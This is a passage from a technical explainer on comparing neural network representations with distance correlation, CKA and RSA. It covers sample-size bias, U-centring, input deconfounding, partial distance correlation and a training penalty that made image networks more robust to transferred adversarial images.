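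Because the rows and columns of $C$ sum to zero, $P^t$ equals $\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top} + \alpha^t C^t$. The multi-step score is therefore the ordinary score computed on the $t$-th power of the centred table, which gives the largest directions even more weight. In the example with one large direction and 99 small ones, the large direction's variance is 100 times that of each small one, and squaring the table raises the ratio to 10,000. A larger $t$ may help if the small directions are mostly noise, but it can only worsen the problem that Ding and colleagues found.

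A second version multiplies the matrices of several layers together to compare whole networks instead of pairs of layers. Its theory assumes that the layers share content but that each layer's noise is independent of the others', which is doubtful when each layer computes its activations from the previous one. Khandait and Gerken tested their measures on ReSi, a benchmark with 14 architectures trained on 7 datasets in three domains, and report the best results so far in several language and vision settings. The gain shows that the details of a measure can matter, but it comes from the new versions and not from choosing distance correlation over CKA.

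In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the last hidden layers of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their main measure was CKNNA, a measure related to CKA that focuses on each input's nearest neighbours. They used plain distance correlation as a check because it takes all distances into account. The two measures were highly correlated across pairs of models.

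Although the two measures ranked pairs of models alike, they were highest on different kinds of input. The team compared the models on materials, which most of them had seen in training, and on molecules of a kind that most had not. CKNNA was higher on the materials, and distance correlation was higher on the molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that on unfamiliar inputs nearly all the models produce similar representations that lack important information. If so, a high distance correlation on those inputs means that the models capture the same coarse structure and miss the same details.

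### Too few inputs for the number of units

Small samples inflate plain distance correlation far more for layers than for single units. In a wide layer, the distances between different inputs are all nearly equal, while the distance from each input to itself is 0. The centred table therefore has large negative numbers on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. This is true of any wide layer, so two unrelated wide layers have similar tables.

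Linear CKA has the same bias because each input is very similar to itself. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two random layers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ units and $n$ inputs, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p_2}{p_2+n+1}}$$

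For distance correlation, a similar calculation with two wide layers of $p$ independent normal units gives a squared score of about $4p/(4p+n)$. The table shows both formulas' predictions for unrelated layers of 512 units.

| Inputs | Linear CKA | Squared distance correlation | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

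A sample of 10,000 inputs is ample for comparing two single units, but it still gives two unrelated layers a distance correlation of 0.41. Units in trained layers are correlated, so the layers behave as if they had fewer units, which reduces the inflation by an amount that nobody knows in advance.

The bias also grows with width, so it can be mistaken for a real result. Kornblith and colleagues report that wider networks learn more similar representations. With too few inputs, plain CKA would rise with width even if the networks had nothing in common.

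U-centring removes this inflation from distance correlation, as it does for single units. Kornblith and colleagues adopted it from Székely and Rizzo for a debiased version of CKA. RSA doesn't have this problem, because it leaves out the diagonal.

Murphy and colleagues show what can happen without the correction. They compared two image networks with fMRI and MEG brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For fMRI, which measures blood flow, they used one picture from each of 720 categories, and for MEG, which measures magnetic fields, they used one from each of 1,854. Plain CKA was high between the networks and the recordings, but it was also high between the networks and random numbers. Shuffling the pictures so that each brain response was paired with the wrong picture lowered the fMRI scores slightly and did not lower the MEG scores.

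Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data. For the real data, it was small but positive with fMRI and zero with MEG. The apparent similarity between the networks and the MEG recordings was therefore entirely an artefact, at least for the layers and sensors compared. Comparing the plain score with a shuffled baseline would also have shown this.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

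Two layers can also be similar because neither has changed its inputs much. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, their activation patterns in an early layer will usually be close together, whatever the weights are. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images.

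Their repair is to subtract the part of each layer's similarity table that the inputs explain. If $K$ is a layer's table and $K_0$ is the same kind of table computed from the raw pixels, they use

$$K - \frac{\langle K, K_0\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}\,K_0$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products. After this step, the score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair. That demonstration used only 20 images, so part of the original 0.99 could have come from small-sample bias and not from the pixels.

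A larger test used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how often the scores were clearly higher than those of random networks. Averaged over the blocks of layers, this was true of CKA for 24% of the pairs before the repair and 50% after it. For RSA, the share rose from 2% to 25%. In the third and fourth blocks, every trained pair scored clearly higher than the random networks with the repaired CKA, but none did with the original. In the deeper blocks, no pair did with either version, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes.

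The original score wasn't exactly wrong, because the random networks do arrange the photographs in similar ways. Both preserve much of the arrangement of the pixels, but this isn't evidence that they learned the same thing. Subtracting the pixel table can also remove too much. If training taught two networks to preserve some aspect of the pixels, such as overall colour, the subtraction removes that learned similarity along with the accidental similarity.

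### What one network has that another lacks

Partial distance correlation uses the same kind of subtraction with U-centred distance tables, and the third table can come from another network instead of the inputs. For layers $X$ and $Y$ and a third set of activations $Z$, its population value is

$$\mathcal R^*(X,Y;Z) = \frac{\mathcal R^2_{XY}-\mathcal R^2_{XZ}\,\mathcal R^2_{YZ}}{\sqrt{1-\mathcal R^4_{XZ}}\,\sqrt{1-\mathcal R^4_{YZ}}}$$

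U-centring removes bias, and it is also necessary here for subtracting one distance table from another. With ordinary centring, the remainder usually isn't the centred table of any set of points. Székely and Rizzo prove that with U-centring it always is, and that the points need at most $n-2$ dimensions. The remainder can therefore be treated as the U-centred distance table of a layer.

Partial distance correlation isn't an exact test of whether two layers still share anything after accounting for a third. In one of their examples, $X$ and $Y$ each add independent noise to the same normal variable $Z$. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, so their ordinary partial correlation is 0, but their partial distance correlation is 0.024. A very small positive value is therefore poor evidence that two layers share something beyond the third.

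Zhen and colleagues used the method to examine what one image network has learned that another has not. To represent what there was to learn, they used BERT to turn each ImageNet class name into a vector. The names of similar things should have nearby vectors, so "cat" should be closer to "dog" than to "airplane". They measured the squared distance correlation between each network's last features and these label vectors, then removed the other network's table and measured it again. The networks included ViT, which is a vision transformer, and the ResNets and VGG, which are convolutional networks.

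| Network X | Network Y | X and labels | Y and labels | X and labels, Y removed | Y and labels, X removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ResNet 18 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ViT | ResNet 50 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| ViT | ResNet 152 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| ViT large | ViT | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| ResNet 152 | ResNet 50 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
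| ResNet 50 | VGG 19 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

In the first row, ViT keeps most of its relation to the labels when ResNet 18 is taken out, but ResNet 18 loses most of its own when ViT is taken out. So ViT's features account for most of the relation between ResNet 18's features and the class names, and for a good deal more. We can also use this row to estimate how similar the two networks are. If the squared distance correlation between them were about 0.45, ViT's value with ResNet 18 taken out would be $(0.042 - 0.45\times0.025)/\sqrt{1-0.45^2} = 0.034$, close to the reported 0.035, and ResNet 18's value with ViT taken out would be 0.007. The same calculation gives a squared distance correlation of roughly 0.8 between the two vision transformers.

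These scores depend on how BERT arranges the class names, so Zhen and colleagues claim too much when they describe the scores as the amount of information that a network contains about the true classes. A network can tell cats from dogs perfectly without placing them close together. ResNet 152 classifies 82.5% of images correctly and ResNet 50 only 79.0%, yet ResNet 152 has a much weaker relation to the labels. Zhen and colleagues suggest that the deeper network concentrates on local structure that has little to do with language. The two networks may also have been trained differently.

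### Training two networks to differ

Distance correlation changes smoothly with the activations, so it can also serve as a penalty during training. Zhen and colleagues trained one network normally and a second one of the same design with the loss

$$\text{classification loss} + 0.05\times\text{distance correlation between the two networks' last features}$$

They wanted to protect the second network against adversarial images made to fool the first. Such images often fool other networks of the same design. The table gives the second network's accuracy in percent on clean images and under one of the stronger attacks they tried. ResNet 18 was trained on CIFAR-10 and the others on ImageNet.

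| Network | Clean, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | Attacked, no penalty | Attacked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 18 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 49.4 | 59.3 |
| MobileNet-v3-small | 47.2 | 42.3 | 24.8 | 33.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 19.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet 34 | 64.0 | 63.8 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| ResNet 152 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 53.5 | 56.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 percentage points for the three smaller networks, but by only 1 to 3 points for ResNet 34 and ResNet 152. It lowered MobileNet's accuracy on clean images by almost 5 points. Zhen and colleagues report that it increased training time by about 20%. Each condition used one pair of networks, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

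They describe the resulting features as independent, which can't be literally true. Both networks predict the class from these features and are usually right on CIFAR-10, so each network's features contain a lot of information about the other's. The penalty can at most reduce what the two sets of features share beyond the class.

The penalty also overestimates the dependence it is meant to reduce. It uses the plain estimator on batches of 128 images for ResNet 18, whose last feature layer has 512 units. Two unrelated layers of 512 independent units would have a distance correlation of about 0.97 on a batch that small. Trained features vary along far fewer directions, so the inflation must be lower, but the second network could still reduce its penalty partly by using fewer directions instead of different ones. Training with the U-centred estimator and comparing the results would show how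 much of the benefit comes from features that really differ.
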